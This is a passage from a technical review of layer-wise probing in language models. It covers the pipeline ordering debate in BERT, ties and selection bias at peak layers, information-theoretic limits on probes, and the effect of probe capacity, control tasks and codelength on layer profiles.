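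Niu and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't average layer numbers. They ranked each task's gains by size and measured how closely the ranking followed depth. The value was positive for all eight tasks, which means that gains tended to shrink with depth in each one. This tendency was strongest for parts of speech (0.659) and weakest for relation classification (0.261). These values give the last row of the table, so the pipeline order still holds, but in a weaker form. Niu and colleagues had to read the ranks off unlabelled bar charts because the original paper did not print the scores.

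They call the pipeline claim "at best, inconclusive". In their view, the same data fit a model in which surface, syntactic and semantic information run in parallel through all the layers, with semantic information spread more evenly. Context length could also explain the expected layers, since tasks later in the pipeline tend to depend on words that are further apart.

### The parallel claim about surface, syntax and meaning

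Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah reached a similar conclusion in 2019 by a simpler route. They trained a separate probe on each layer of BERT-base, using ten tasks, and concluded that surface information is at the bottom, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. Niu and colleagues list the peak layers:

| Level | Tasks and peak layers |
|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length 3, which word appears 4 |
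| Syntactic | Depth of the grammatical tree 6, top-level phrases 7, two words swapped 9 |
| Semantic | Subject number 6, object number 7, tense 9, clauses swapped 9, out-of-place word 12 |

To test whether the tasks follow the predicted order, Niu and colleagues used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. It is based on the number of task pairs in the predicted order minus the number in reverse order, with an adjustment for ties. τ is 0.596 across all ten tasks but falls to 0.269 without the two surface tasks.

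The peak layers show where the difference comes from. All 16 pairs of a surface task and a deeper task are in the predicted order. Of the 15 pairs of a syntactic task and a semantic task, eight are in the predicted order, three are reversed and four are tied. The peaks are therefore good evidence that surface properties peak first, but little evidence that syntax peaks before meaning. When Niu and colleagues instead assigned each task a different layer, choosing the assignment with the highest combined accuracy, τ for the eight deeper tasks was only 0.049.

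Small changes in accuracy could also move the peaks. For tense, accuracy varied by no more than 0.3 percentage points across layers 6 to 11, so we learn little about BERT from the peak at layer 9.

However, the result also depends on which tasks count as semantic. A reviewer objected that tense, subject number and object number are arguably grammatical, and Niu and colleagues agreed. Moving those three tasks to the syntactic group leaves two semantic tasks, with peaks at layers 9 and 12. Ten of the resulting 12 pairs are in the predicted order and two are tied, which raises τ for syntax and meaning to about 0.60. Two tasks are too few to establish the claim, but the change shows that the low correlation is not decisive evidence against it.

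### GridLoc and the trouble with attention weights

Niu and colleagues also built a probe, GridLoc, which weights both tokens and layers. For each layer, a small recurrent network processes the whole sentence's vectors and gives every token a weight, and the probe uses these weights to average the tokens into one vector. It then weights the layers and averages their vectors into one, which a classifier uses to make its prediction. GridLoc calculates new layer weights for every sentence, whereas Tenney and colleagues learned one set per task.

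They ran it on BERT-base with the ten tasks that Jawahar and colleagues used, repeating each task with 20 random seeds and recording 30 stages of training. As before, the correlation between a task's top layer and its place in the pipeline was higher with the surface tasks (0.503) than without them (0.134). The 600 data points per task make these correlations look more precise than they are, since many are snapshots of the same training run and there are only ten tasks.

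GridLoc's layer weights varied a lot from sentence to sentence. The standard deviation of the highest-weighted layer ranged from 0.6 layers for tree depth to 2.4 layers for tense. The weights also varied between runs. On the task of spotting two swapped words, the standard deviation was 2.16 layers with one seed, and the last layer had the most weight for a cluster of sentences. With another seed, the standard deviation was 0.78 layers and there was no such cluster. BERT was the same in both runs, so this difference must come from the probe.

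The token weights were much steadier. For nearly every task, the probe focused on the same token at all layers, usually an obvious one such as the subject noun for subject number or the verb for tense. The exception was tree depth, where the probe attended to prepositions mostly in lower layers (3.2 on average) and to nouns in higher ones (7.3). Niu and colleagues point out that prepositions and nouns are both parts of speech, which a pipeline would handle at a single stage.

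All of this assumes that an attention weight measures importance, which is contested. Niu and colleagues acknowledge this but consider attention a good indicator on the whole. They also argue that using attention avoids overfitting because the probe is not trained to produce particular weights. That argument is weak, because training adjusts the weights and the classifier together to reduce the same loss, so the weights can also fit noise in the training data.

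GridLoc's layer weights, like the mixing weights of Tenney and colleagues, are also hard to interpret because neighbouring layers share most of their content. If layers 6 and 7 are equally informative, the probe can put its weight on either one, or split it between them, and predict just as well. The size of the vectors matters too, since a small weight on a long vector can contribute as much as a large weight on a short one. GridLoc is therefore good evidence that a single layer number hides variation between sentences and runs, but weaker evidence about where BERT stores the information.

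### Whether the order holds in other models

Most of the early evidence for the pipeline comes from BERT and its variants. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 studies of how Transformers handle syntax. BERT alone accounted for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together for 58%. Studies of models that read from left to right rarely relied on probing alone. Graichen and colleagues note that earlier reviews placed much of the syntactic information in the middle layers, but found the studies too varied in concepts and methods to support a general conclusion.

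*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) probed a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one on four tasks. Both models roughly followed the pipeline, though the most informative layers were consistently earlier in the multilingual model. However, a closer look at part-of-speech tagging did not support a neat sequence of stages.

The broadest test is *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), whose October 2025 version probed 25 models, including modern ones such as Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, on eight linguistic tasks. Li and Subramani found that the broad order persists: parts of speech and dependencies in early layers, entities and semantic roles in the middle, and coreference and relations later. The order is therefore unlikely to be specific to BERT or to masked-word training. This does not settle the objections of Niu and colleagues, because a bias in the measurement could produce the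 same order in every model. For example, if harder tasks always have more spread-out gains, their expected layers will be higher in Qwen2.5 as well.

The version that Li and Subramani (2026) published the following July focuses on a word's identity and its inflection (features such as tense and number). In the English results of an earlier version, linear probes identified a word's dictionary form with 80–100% accuracy in the first layers but did worse in later ones, falling in one model from about 90% to 30%. For inflection, accuracy stayed between 90% and 100% at every layer. A curve that flat has a peak only because some layer has to score highest. Three of the five tasks that Jawahar and colleagues counted as semantic were about tense or number, so their peaks may be equally uninformative.

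### Ties and the best of many layers

Layers often tie when a task is easy for the probe. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained probes to tell true answers from false ones in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On three natural-language datasets, the best layers fell within blocks 13 to 18 of 32 in Llama and Mistral, and blocks 19 to 25 of 28 in Qwen. On a fourth dataset, made up of simple statements about topics such as capital cities and chemical symbols, the best layer for Llama's linear probe was the last, block 32.

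AUROC reached its maximum of 1.000 at several of Llama's late blocks, so the choice between them is arbitrary, as Aiersilan points out. The result therefore doesn't show that Llama recognises simple falsehoods only at the very end. A different score might have separated these blocks. The linear probe at block 32 had an AUROC of 1.000 but labelled only 93.3% of the statements correctly, so accuracy could still differ between blocks. Codelength, which also reflects how hard the probe is to learn, can distinguish layers that tie on accuracy.

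Near-ties cause the same problem less obviously. On HaluEval-QA, a natural-language dataset, the best linear probe for Qwen had an AUROC of 0.997 at block 19, and the best small neural network had 0.998 at block 25. The peaks are six blocks apart, but their scores differ by only 0.001. Each dataset had at most 400 examples, and the fifth used for testing was too few to reliably detect a difference that small.

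Picking the best layer also inflates its score, because each layer's measured accuracy depends partly on chance and the highest is likely to have benefited from it. Suppose 12 layers each have a true accuracy of 90% and each is tested on 800 examples. If the errors were independent across layers, the highest score would be about 1.7 percentage points too high on average. In practice, the bias is usually smaller, because neighbouring layers are similar and all the probes are tested on the same examples.

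One remedy is to choose the layer on different data from the data used to score it. *Character Information in Language Models*, which probed 12 layers of each model with about 800 examples per task, divided its words into three groups and scored each group at the layer that did best on the other two. Taking the maximum over layers instead raised the score by at most 1.9 percentage points on any task. The true bias may be a little larger, because the probes used to choose each group's layer had been trained partly on that group.

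This correction fixes the score but does not make the peak layer more meaningful. The same paper found that some profiles have two separate rises. When the prompt asked for a word's last letter, decodability at the answer position showed an early bump at about 10% of depth, similar in models of every size, and a second rise past the halfway point that was much stronger in larger models. The peak layer can therefore come from the early bump in a small model and the late rise in a large one. A table of peak layers would make this look like one process happening later in larger models, when the difference is that the second rise is stronger.

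### Reporting more than one number

A simple improvement is to report the band of near-best layers, meaning every layer whose score is within a stated distance of the highest. In the five-layer example, the band is layers 2 to 4 for the first model and 0 to 2 for the second, and neither depends on how the software breaks ties. Rahul and colleagues did this for an audio model, listing the layers that scored within 5% of the peak. If the bands for two properties overlap heavily, there is no good basis for saying one property comes before the other.

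The width of the band should reflect the uncertainty in the scores, which has at least two sources. One is variation in probe training, which researchers can measure by repeating the training with different random seeds. Aiersilan used three seeds and found that AUROC at the best layers had a standard deviation of at most 0.025. The other is the choice of test examples, and repeating the training doesn't measure its effect if the examples stay the same. With about 80 test examples, an AUROC of 0.91 has a standard error of roughly 0.03.

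*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* measured the second source with a bootstrap. It drew new test sets at random from the original, allowing repeats, and found the peak layer for each. For most relations, the middle 95% of these peaks covered a broad range of layers. The paper concluded that the information was diffuse, with no special layers for particular relations. Without these ranges, its peak layers could have been mistaken for evidence of another pipeline.

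Printing the value for every layer takes little effort and lets readers calculate whichever summary they prefer. Niu and colleagues had to work from ranks because Tenney and colleagues published their layer-by-layer results only as charts. A plot is more useful if it also marks chance performance and includes layer 0, so that readers can see how much of a plateau was already present in the embedding.

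A monitor can also use every layer instead of choosing one. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, call the usual choice of a layer "unprincipled". They calculate how each token's vector changes from one layer to the next and give the full sequence to a small recurrent network, which learns to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They report that the network generalized to new datasets better than linear probes did. Simpler summaries of these changes, such as how far the vector moves at each layer, worked only on some datasets and models. The recurrent network is much more flexible than a linear probe, so some of its advantage may come from that flexibility and not from using every layer.

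## Why a rising curve does not mean that information was added

If a probe does better at layer 8 than at layer 2, this usually means that information about the property has become easier for the probe to extract. Layer 8 often cannot contain more information about the property than layer 2, as Claude Shannon's theory of communication defines information.

### The data processing inequality

Shannon measured uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no label whose two values are equally likely has an uncertainty, or entropy, of one bit. The mutual information between an input X and a label Y is the amount by which seeing X reduces that uncertainty:

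I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y) is the entropy of the label and H(Y | X) is the average entropy that remains once X is known. According to the data processing inequality, if Z is a function of X, then

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

The reason is simple. Anyone who has X can calculate Z, so any prediction that is possible from Z is also possible from X.

A language model's weights stay fixed while it runs, so its activations are a function of the input text and cannot contain more Shannon information about a label than the text does. This is true even for a label such as the truth of "Canberra is the capital of Australia", where the weights store facts that the sentence doesn't prove. Mutual information measures what an ideal reader could learn from the text if they already knew how sentences and labels go together. That reader could determine the label from the sentence alone, so the weights add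 no information.

When Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes, they noticed that their ResNet-50 probes improved with depth, even though no layer can add information about the label. Whether a photograph shows a lion, for example, is at most one bit of information, and the input already contains it. They concluded that neural networks are about producing computationally useful representations, not about information content in Shannon's sense. To illustrate, they compared a picture of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of an image file, which contains more information but, unlike the picture, would not help someone escape the lion.

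### The argument from a perfect probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used the inequality to question whether probing makes sense at all. They treat a probe as a tool for estimating mutual information. A probe's average loss in bits cannot be lower than H(Y | R), where R is its input representation. H(Y) minus the loss is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. If the purpose of a probe is to estimate mutual information, there is no reason to prefer simple probes.

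They then assume that BERT never produces the same vector for two words in different contexts, so one can in principle recover the sentence from its vectors. The inequality then applies in both directions, and BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about any label as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would do equally well on the sentence and on every layer that satisfies the assumption, so its profile across those layers would be flat. If it did better on BERT's vectors than on the isolated word, the gain would show how much context helps to determine, say, a word's part of speech, which is a property of the language rather than of BERT.

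Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, on part-of-speech tagging in 11 languages. In theory, BERT's vectors cannot be less informative, because they identify the word. But the estimate for BERT was lower in six languages, by as much as 4.2% of the label's entropy in Turkish, even though each estimate came from the best of 50 trained probes. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to finite training data. The estimated gain from using BERT is accurate only if both probes fall equally far short of the ideal, a condition that *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) also stresses. So the experiments partly measured how easily a probe could learn the task from each kind of vector, which does not affect mutual information.

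### A whole sequence and a single position

The inequality applies differently to all of a layer's vectors together and to the vector at one token. Write Sₖ for the complete set of vectors at layer k. Each block computes Sₖ₊₁ from Sₖ and nothing else, so

I(S₀; Y) ≥ I(S₁; Y) ≥ … ≥ I(S_L; Y)

From one layer to the next, the information in the whole sequence can only stay the same or fall. But most probes read a single token's vector, which can gain information because attention brings it in from other positions, as happens at the full stop in the noun-number example.

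This explains why information about a token's identity could recover in the top layers of the masked-token model that Voita and colleagues trained. They point out that an entire layer could not regain lost information, and infer that the extra information came from other tokens. A plain multilayer perceptron has no other positions to draw on, and *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) derives a steady decrease in information from layer to layer.

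An average over tokens can gain information too. Without position vectors, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average embedding, so no probe can recover who bit whom from that average. Once attention has mixed information about word order into the vectors, the two averages can differ.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that a position in a left-to-right model can gain information only from earlier tokens. Pimentel and colleagues give the example "love is blind", where the context shows that "love" is a noun. BERT can use that context at the position of "love", but GPT-2 can't at any layer because the context comes later.

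When a probing curve rises gradually at the last token, little of the rise may be new Shannon information. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in left-to-right Transformers with standard random initialisation and training, different prompts give different last-token vectors with probability one. They also compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two identical in any model or layer they tested. Their algorithm reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error from the vectors at every position of one layer of GPT-2 Small.

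If the last token's vector already identifies the prompt after the first block, it contains all the information the prompt has about any label, so later blocks cannot add Shannon information about the label at that position. In *How Much is Left?*, the study of remaining answer length, the layer-0 probe did badly, so the length was not readable from the current token alone and some information had to come from earlier tokens. But most of the improvement came in the middle third of the network, many blocks after attention could first have brought that information in, so this later improvement probably reflects further processing of information that was already there.

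This reasoning counts any difference between two vectors, however small. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest prompts were 0.001 apart at layer 1 and 0.62 apart at the last layer, and a probe trained on a few thousand examples could easily miss the smaller gap. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) used a coarser measure, the estimated entropy of the vectors at fixed token positions in Llama 3.2-1B, and found that it grew with depth, which the paper attributes to blocks adding context. This finding is compatible with the reasoning above if the estimate misses very small differences, but then the amount of information at a position depends on how small a difference the measure can detect.

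### Usable information

Most replies to Pimentel and colleagues accept the theorem but reject mutual information as the goal of probing. In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that an encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version. Giving every sentence its own serial number would also preserve all the information, but the numbers would be a poor representation. Pimentel and colleagues had already allowed that BERT might make information easier to extract. They asked for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction and named one existing work as a possible attempt.

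That attempt was *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020). It replaces the ideal reader with a stated family V of predictors, such as all linear probes. Write f[x](y) for the probability that predictor f gives to label y after seeing x. Then

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) that any f in V can reach

H_V(Y) = the same, for predictors in V that see no input

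I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The last line defines usable information. For a balanced yes-or-no label, H_V(Y) is one bit, so if the best linear probe has an average loss of 0.3 bits, the usable information is 0.7 bits. Usable information can't be negative, because the definition requires that predictors in V be able to ignore the input.

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed size, usable information equals R² multiplied by the variance of the label. A profile of R², like the one for pitch in Gemma-4-12B, therefore estimates usable information on a different scale.

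Processing can increase usable information, although the data processing inequality rules this out for Shannon information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption, which adds no Shannon information but makes a message far more useful to any realistic reader. Usable information can also increase between layers. Let t be the computation that turns layer k's vector x into layer k+1's vector. A linear probe f on layer k+1 computes f(t(x)). If t is nonlinear, f(t(x)) may not be a linear function of x, in which case no linear probe on layer k can match it.

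Suppose a block maps the layer-k vector x to t(x), and f is a linear probe on the next layer. If t is linear, f(t(x)) is also a linear function of x, so the best linear probe on layer k does at least as well as f. If the best possible linear probe at a single position improves from one layer to the next, the block must therefore have either transformed the vector nonlinearly or brought in something from another position. A rise is thus informative about the model even when no Shannon information has been added.

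Usable information about one thing can rise while usable information about another falls. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) tested how well a linear decoder could reconstruct the patch of input that a layer had read. In ResNet-50, R² fell from about 1.0 at the first layer with filters wider than one pixel to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last such layer. In Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50, class labels became easier to decode at deeper layers.

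The definition of V-information assumes enough data to find the best predictor in V, which probing studies rarely have. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed evaluating probes by codelength, which depends on how hard the probe is to learn as well as how well it predicts the labels. Mutual information limits how much a probe can compress the labels, but a good representation also shortens the code by allowing a simpler probe.

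Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, revised the original argument in a similar direction. They measure the information that a learner with particular prior beliefs can extract after seeing a given number of examples. Processing the input can increase this information, and adding input can reduce it. With very little data, a learner using BERT's vectors did worse than one that learned only how common each label was. As the data grow, the measure approaches usable information, or mutual information if the learner's family of predictors includes the true relationship. Pimentel and Cotterell concede that the 2020 analysis covered only this limit, where there is no point in using a pre-trained model.

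### A label that is the product of two signs

A profile can rise and fall while the Shannon information stays constant. For example, suppose a review contains one adjective. Let a be +1 if the adjective is favourable ("good") and −1 if it is unfavourable ("bad"). Let b be +1 if the adjective stands alone and −1 if "not" comes before it. The label is the product ab, which is +1 if the phrase is positive ("good" or "not bad") and −1 if it is negative ("bad" or "not good"). All four combinations of a and b are equally common.

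At layer 1 the vector is (a, b, 0). The two signs determine the label, which is their product, so the vector contains one bit of information about it. But neither sign is correlated with the label, because the label is positive half the time for either value of a and for either value of b. The best linear least-squares prediction is therefore zero for every phrase, and R² is 0.

A linear threshold can do somewhat better. The rule "positive if a + b − 1 > 0" classifies "good", "not good" and "bad" correctly, but gets "not bad" wrong. No linear rule gets all four right. Let the score be ua + vb + c. If "good" and "not bad" are both called positive, then u + v + c and −u − v + c are above zero, so c > 0. If "not good" and "bad" are both called negative, then u − v + c and −u + v + c are below zero, so c < 0.

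Layer 2 writes the product into the empty third coordinate. An MLP can do this with two hidden units, because ab = |a + b| − 1. A linear probe then only has to read that coordinate. Layer 3 subtracts the product from it.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | (a, b, 0) | (a, b, ab) | (a, b, 0) |
| Shannon information about the label | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| R² of a least-squares probe | 0 | 1 | 0 |
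| Usable information for a linear probe | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Accuracy of the best linear threshold | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Accuracy of the best probe with two hidden units | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Fitting a linear probe in the usual way would not even produce the 75% rule, because the probe's average log loss is lowest when all its weights are zero.

The same R² profile could come from a model that gains and then loses information. Suppose that at layer 1 the word "not" is represented only at its own position, so the adjective's vector is (a, 0, 0) and contains nothing about the label. Attention then copies b to the adjective's position, and an MLP writes the product. If a later block removes both b and the product, the vector again contains nothing about the label, and R² still goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0.

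The falling phone scores described earlier for Gemma-4-12B cannot show whether the model discarded the speech sounds or stored them in a form that a linear probe can't read. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because it covers text tokens and not continuous slices of sound. Even for text, it rules out only exact deletion. If a block shrinks b to nearly zero, the information survives in theory, but a probe trained on a realistic amount of data may never recover it.

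A video model provides a real case that resembles layer 1. An earlier study found that a linear probe on the model's compressed encoding of videos could not tell physically plausible videos from implausible ones, and took this as evidence that the encoding lacked the information. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) applied one fixed nonlinear operation to the same kind of encoding, measuring the size of local changes between frames. A linear probe on the result picked the plausible video in 78% of pairs.

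### What a profile measures

A profile measures how accessible a property is to a given family of probes at a given position, so changing the family can reverse a comparison. Ghorbani's main experiments used models that generate human movement by gradually removing noise and that estimate the finished movement at each step. Linear probes predicted the balance of the final movement better from the best layer (R² of 0.84) than from the estimate (0.72), which suggested that the layers held information missing from the estimate. With more data and equally tuned, more flexible probes, the estimate was slightly ahead (0.89 against 0.86), and adding the layer to it did not improve the prediction. Early in the process, however, the layers still added about 0.08 to the R² for how fast jumping bodies fall.

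Decodability therefore depends on both the activations and the probe, much as solubility depends on both the substance and the solvent. It is still objective, because once the probe family, the position and the examples are fixed, the best achievable score at each layer depends only on the model, and any difference between two layers comes from the blocks between them. Other probe families give different curves that are just as correct. In the product example, the linear probe's curve has a hump and the curve of the probe with hidden units is flat, but both describe the same three layers.

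Linear accessibility is relevant to how the model is organised, which is some reason to give the linear curve special attention. Attention layers and MLPs both begin by taking weighted sums of the rescaled residual stream, so a property that a linear probe can read is roughly one that the next block can use directly. A block that needs the product ab can read it from layer 2 but would have to compute it from layer 1.

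Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how a representation encodes a property. On that reading, a linear probe that succeeds at layer 12 and fails at layer 6 is evidence that the property is linearly encoded at layer 12 but not at layer 6. To argue that the property is missing from layer 6 altogether, one would at least have to show that more flexible probes fail there too. A probe can also score low because the label is hard to predict even from the full input. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares each probe's score with a ceiling set by how well the full input predicts the label.

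## How probe capacity and the choice of score change the curve

The same activations can give a flat curve with one probe and a falling curve with another. Li and Subramani's linear probes became less accurate with depth at identifying a word's lemma (its dictionary form), with the steepest drop in DeBERTa-v3-Large, but stayed accurate on inflection. When they used a small neural network as the probe, lemma accuracy fell less, and inflection accuracy was again high at every layer.

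Li and Subramani conclude that later layers store lemmas in an increasingly nonlinear form, while inflection remains linearly accessible throughout.

### What the gap between two probes shows

The neural network had one hidden layer of 64 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates and outputs zero if the sum is negative, which lets the network use combinations of features that a linear probe can't, such as the product of two signs. If the network recovers a lemma at a late layer where the linear probe fails, the vector must still contain that information. At least part of the fall in DeBERTa's linear curve therefore comes from lemmas becoming harder to extract. We could conclude much less if the network failed, because a larger network or more training examples might have succeeded.

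The Goldfish models are small models that share one architecture, but each was trained on a different language. The accuracies for the two probes are for noun lemmas, averaged over layers. The gap between the probes is not a clean measure of nonlinearity, because the neural network probe sometimes did worse than the other probe.

| Model and language | Linear probe | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
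| DeBERTa-v3-Large, English | 59% | 69% |
| BERT-base, English | 64% | 78% |
| Pythia-6.9B, English | 86% | 77% |
| Goldfish, French | 75% | 89% |
| Goldfish, Chinese | 88% | 77% |

The number of weights in each probe probably explains some of this. A linear probe has one weight for each pair of coordinate and lemma. Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 coordinates and the English data contain 7,848 lemmas, so a linear probe covering all of them has about 32 million weights. The network has fewer than 800,000 because it passes its input through only 64 hidden units. For inflection, which has only eight classes in English, the network is larger, with about 263,000 weights compared with 33,000 for the linear probe. The two probes also minimise different losses (squared error for the linear probe, log loss for the network), so a linear probe with log loss would have been a fairer comparison.

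Li and Subramani also tried random forests, which combine many decision trees. The forests' accuracy on inflection was only 65–90% and declined with depth. The linear probes recovered inflection from the late layers almost perfectly, so this decline must come from the random forest. A decision tree usually tests one coordinate at a time, which works badly when the information is spread across many coordinates.

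In other studies, a more flexible probe has mostly raised the curve without changing its shape. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) probed for the direction and angle of turns described in text. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both linear and nonlinear probes became more accurate over layers 1 to 20 and less accurate over layers 21 to 28. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) studied whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. On a three-way classification, a neural network probe did about 7 percentage points better than a linear probe, and the gap was consistent across layers. On another task, both probes reached about 80%.

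The exceptions tend to be in early layers. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that a neural network probe outperformed a linear one by at most 0.75 points at the layers the paper focused on, but by 6 points at layer 0 of a small Mamba model (an architecture without attention) trained to track nested brackets. The paper suggests that deeper layers put this partly nonlinear information into linear form, as we would expect from the product-of-signs example.

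*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports a much larger shift in onset. In Gemma-2-2B, a neural network probe identified the next item in a sequence with 91% accuracy at layer 5, while the linear readout succeeded only at layer 20, with 60% accuracy. The linear readout was the logit lens, which applies the model's own output weights to an intermediate layer without any training. The 15-layer gap therefore combines the effects of nonlinearity and training. A trained version of the lens moved the linear onset 2 to 5 layers earlier.

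### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with high accuracy may have found the property in the activations, or it may have learned the task itself, for instance by memorising which words are usually nouns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned one of 45 tags to each distinct word in the corpus, with common tags more likely to be chosen. If "key" was assigned the adverb tag, it counted as an adverb in every sentence.

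They relabelled the corpus this way, trained a new probe of the same kind on the same activations, and measured its accuracy on held-out sentences. Because the labels are arbitrary, the probe can do well only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

The activations came from ELMo, a 2018 model with an embedding layer and two recurrent layers, which process a sentence word by word in both directions. These are the results for the first recurrent layer:

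| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the control task, so almost all of its extra capacity went unused on real tags. It also made different mistakes from the linear probe. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", it often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe usually got the tag right. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and then combined them. If so, the probe itself constructed the distinction reflected in its answer.

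Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. With a linear probe on each of ELMo's recurrent layers, Hewitt and Liang found:

| ELMo layer | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Layer 1 has slightly higher accuracy than layer 2, but layer 2 has much higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe on layer 1 did well partly because words are easier to identify there, and a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech.

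This is plausible, but it doesn't mean layer 2 represents parts of speech better. Selectivity rises whenever word identity becomes harder to recover, even if the layer represents parts of speech no differently. Linear probes generally find word identity harder to recover in deeper layers, so a selectivity profile tends to peak later than an accuracy profile of the same model. The two scores don't always favour different layers, though. When Hewitt and Liang probed for which word each word depends on grammatically, their simplest probe scored higher on layer 1 than on layer 2 in both accuracy (89.7% against 84.5%) and selectivity (6.7 against 6.2).

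Selectivity is also hard to interpret when the real task resembles the control task. A word's lemma nearly always follows from the word, just as a control label does, so a probe has to learn thousands of separate pairings for either task. Li and Subramani found selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection in most languages but close to zero for lemmas, and concluded that models store lemmas through memorisation. But the low selectivity for lemmas may reflect the task more than the models.

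*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a more general objection, questioning the assumption that random labels keep the activations from helping on a control task. Its method trains a prompt that makes the language model itself output the tags. This scored 74% on a control task, only 20 points below its score on real tags. It was the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, which contradicted the paper's other evidence. Activations that clearly identify words make any word-based labelling easier to learn, so control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe.

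Control tasks matter most when the same words appear in training and testing. In the noun-number example, the researcher put different nouns in the two sets, so a probe could not use memorised labels, and its control accuracy would be near chance at every layer.

### Codelength

Codelength is the number of bits a sender uses to transmit the labels to a receiver who has only the activations. The sender has both the activations and the labels, and tries to use as few bits as possible. Voita and Titov describe two ways to do this, of which online coding is easier to implement.

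In online coding, the sender divides the labels into blocks. The first block goes without any help from a probe, at log₂K bits per label if there are K classes. Both sides then train identical probes on that block, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until all the labels have arrived. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap and confident mistakes are expensive. If there are S blocks, the first i of them contain tᵢ examples and pᵢ is the probe trained on those examples, then

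codelength = t₁·log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | activations), for i from 1 to S − 1

Suppose a researcher has 800 examples of a yes-or-no property and compares two layers. The costs per label are invented.

| Examples | Layer A, bits per label | Layer B, bits per label | Layer A, total | Layer B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 50 | 90 |
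| 201–400 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 60 | 120 |
| 401–800 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 40 |
| All | | | 250 | 350 |

By the last block, the two probes predict equally well and their accuracies would probably be about the same. Layer B still has a longer code because its probe needed more examples to predict that well. Sending all 800 labels without a probe would take 800 bits. Dividing 800 by the codelength gives the compression, which is 3.2 for layer A and 2.3 for layer B.

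Voita and Titov tested codelength on ELMo with the two tasks Hewitt and Liang used, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

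At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the control task than on the real one, but the control task's codelength is about 1.7 times the real task's, which Voita and Titov round to twice. They describe this as a case where codelength is correct and accuracy is not.

Accuracy seems to be a fair score at layer 0, where it correctly shows that the vectors determine control tags more fully than real ones. A layer-0 vector depends only on the word, and so does a control tag, so a probe can in principle correctly tag every word it saw in training. Real tags sometimes depend on context, which layer 0 doesn't contain ("love" can be a noun or a verb). Codelength also reflects how hard the tags are to learn. Control tags are much harder because the probe must learn each word's tag separately, while real tags follow patterns that it can learn from fewer examples.

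Voita and Titov's other method, variational coding, measures the probe's complexity directly by including the bits needed to encode its weights in the codelength, and it removes units the probe doesn't need. At layer 0, the probe kept 33 and 49 units in its two hidden layers for real tags, but 214 and 137 for control tags. Variational and online coding gave similar codelengths.

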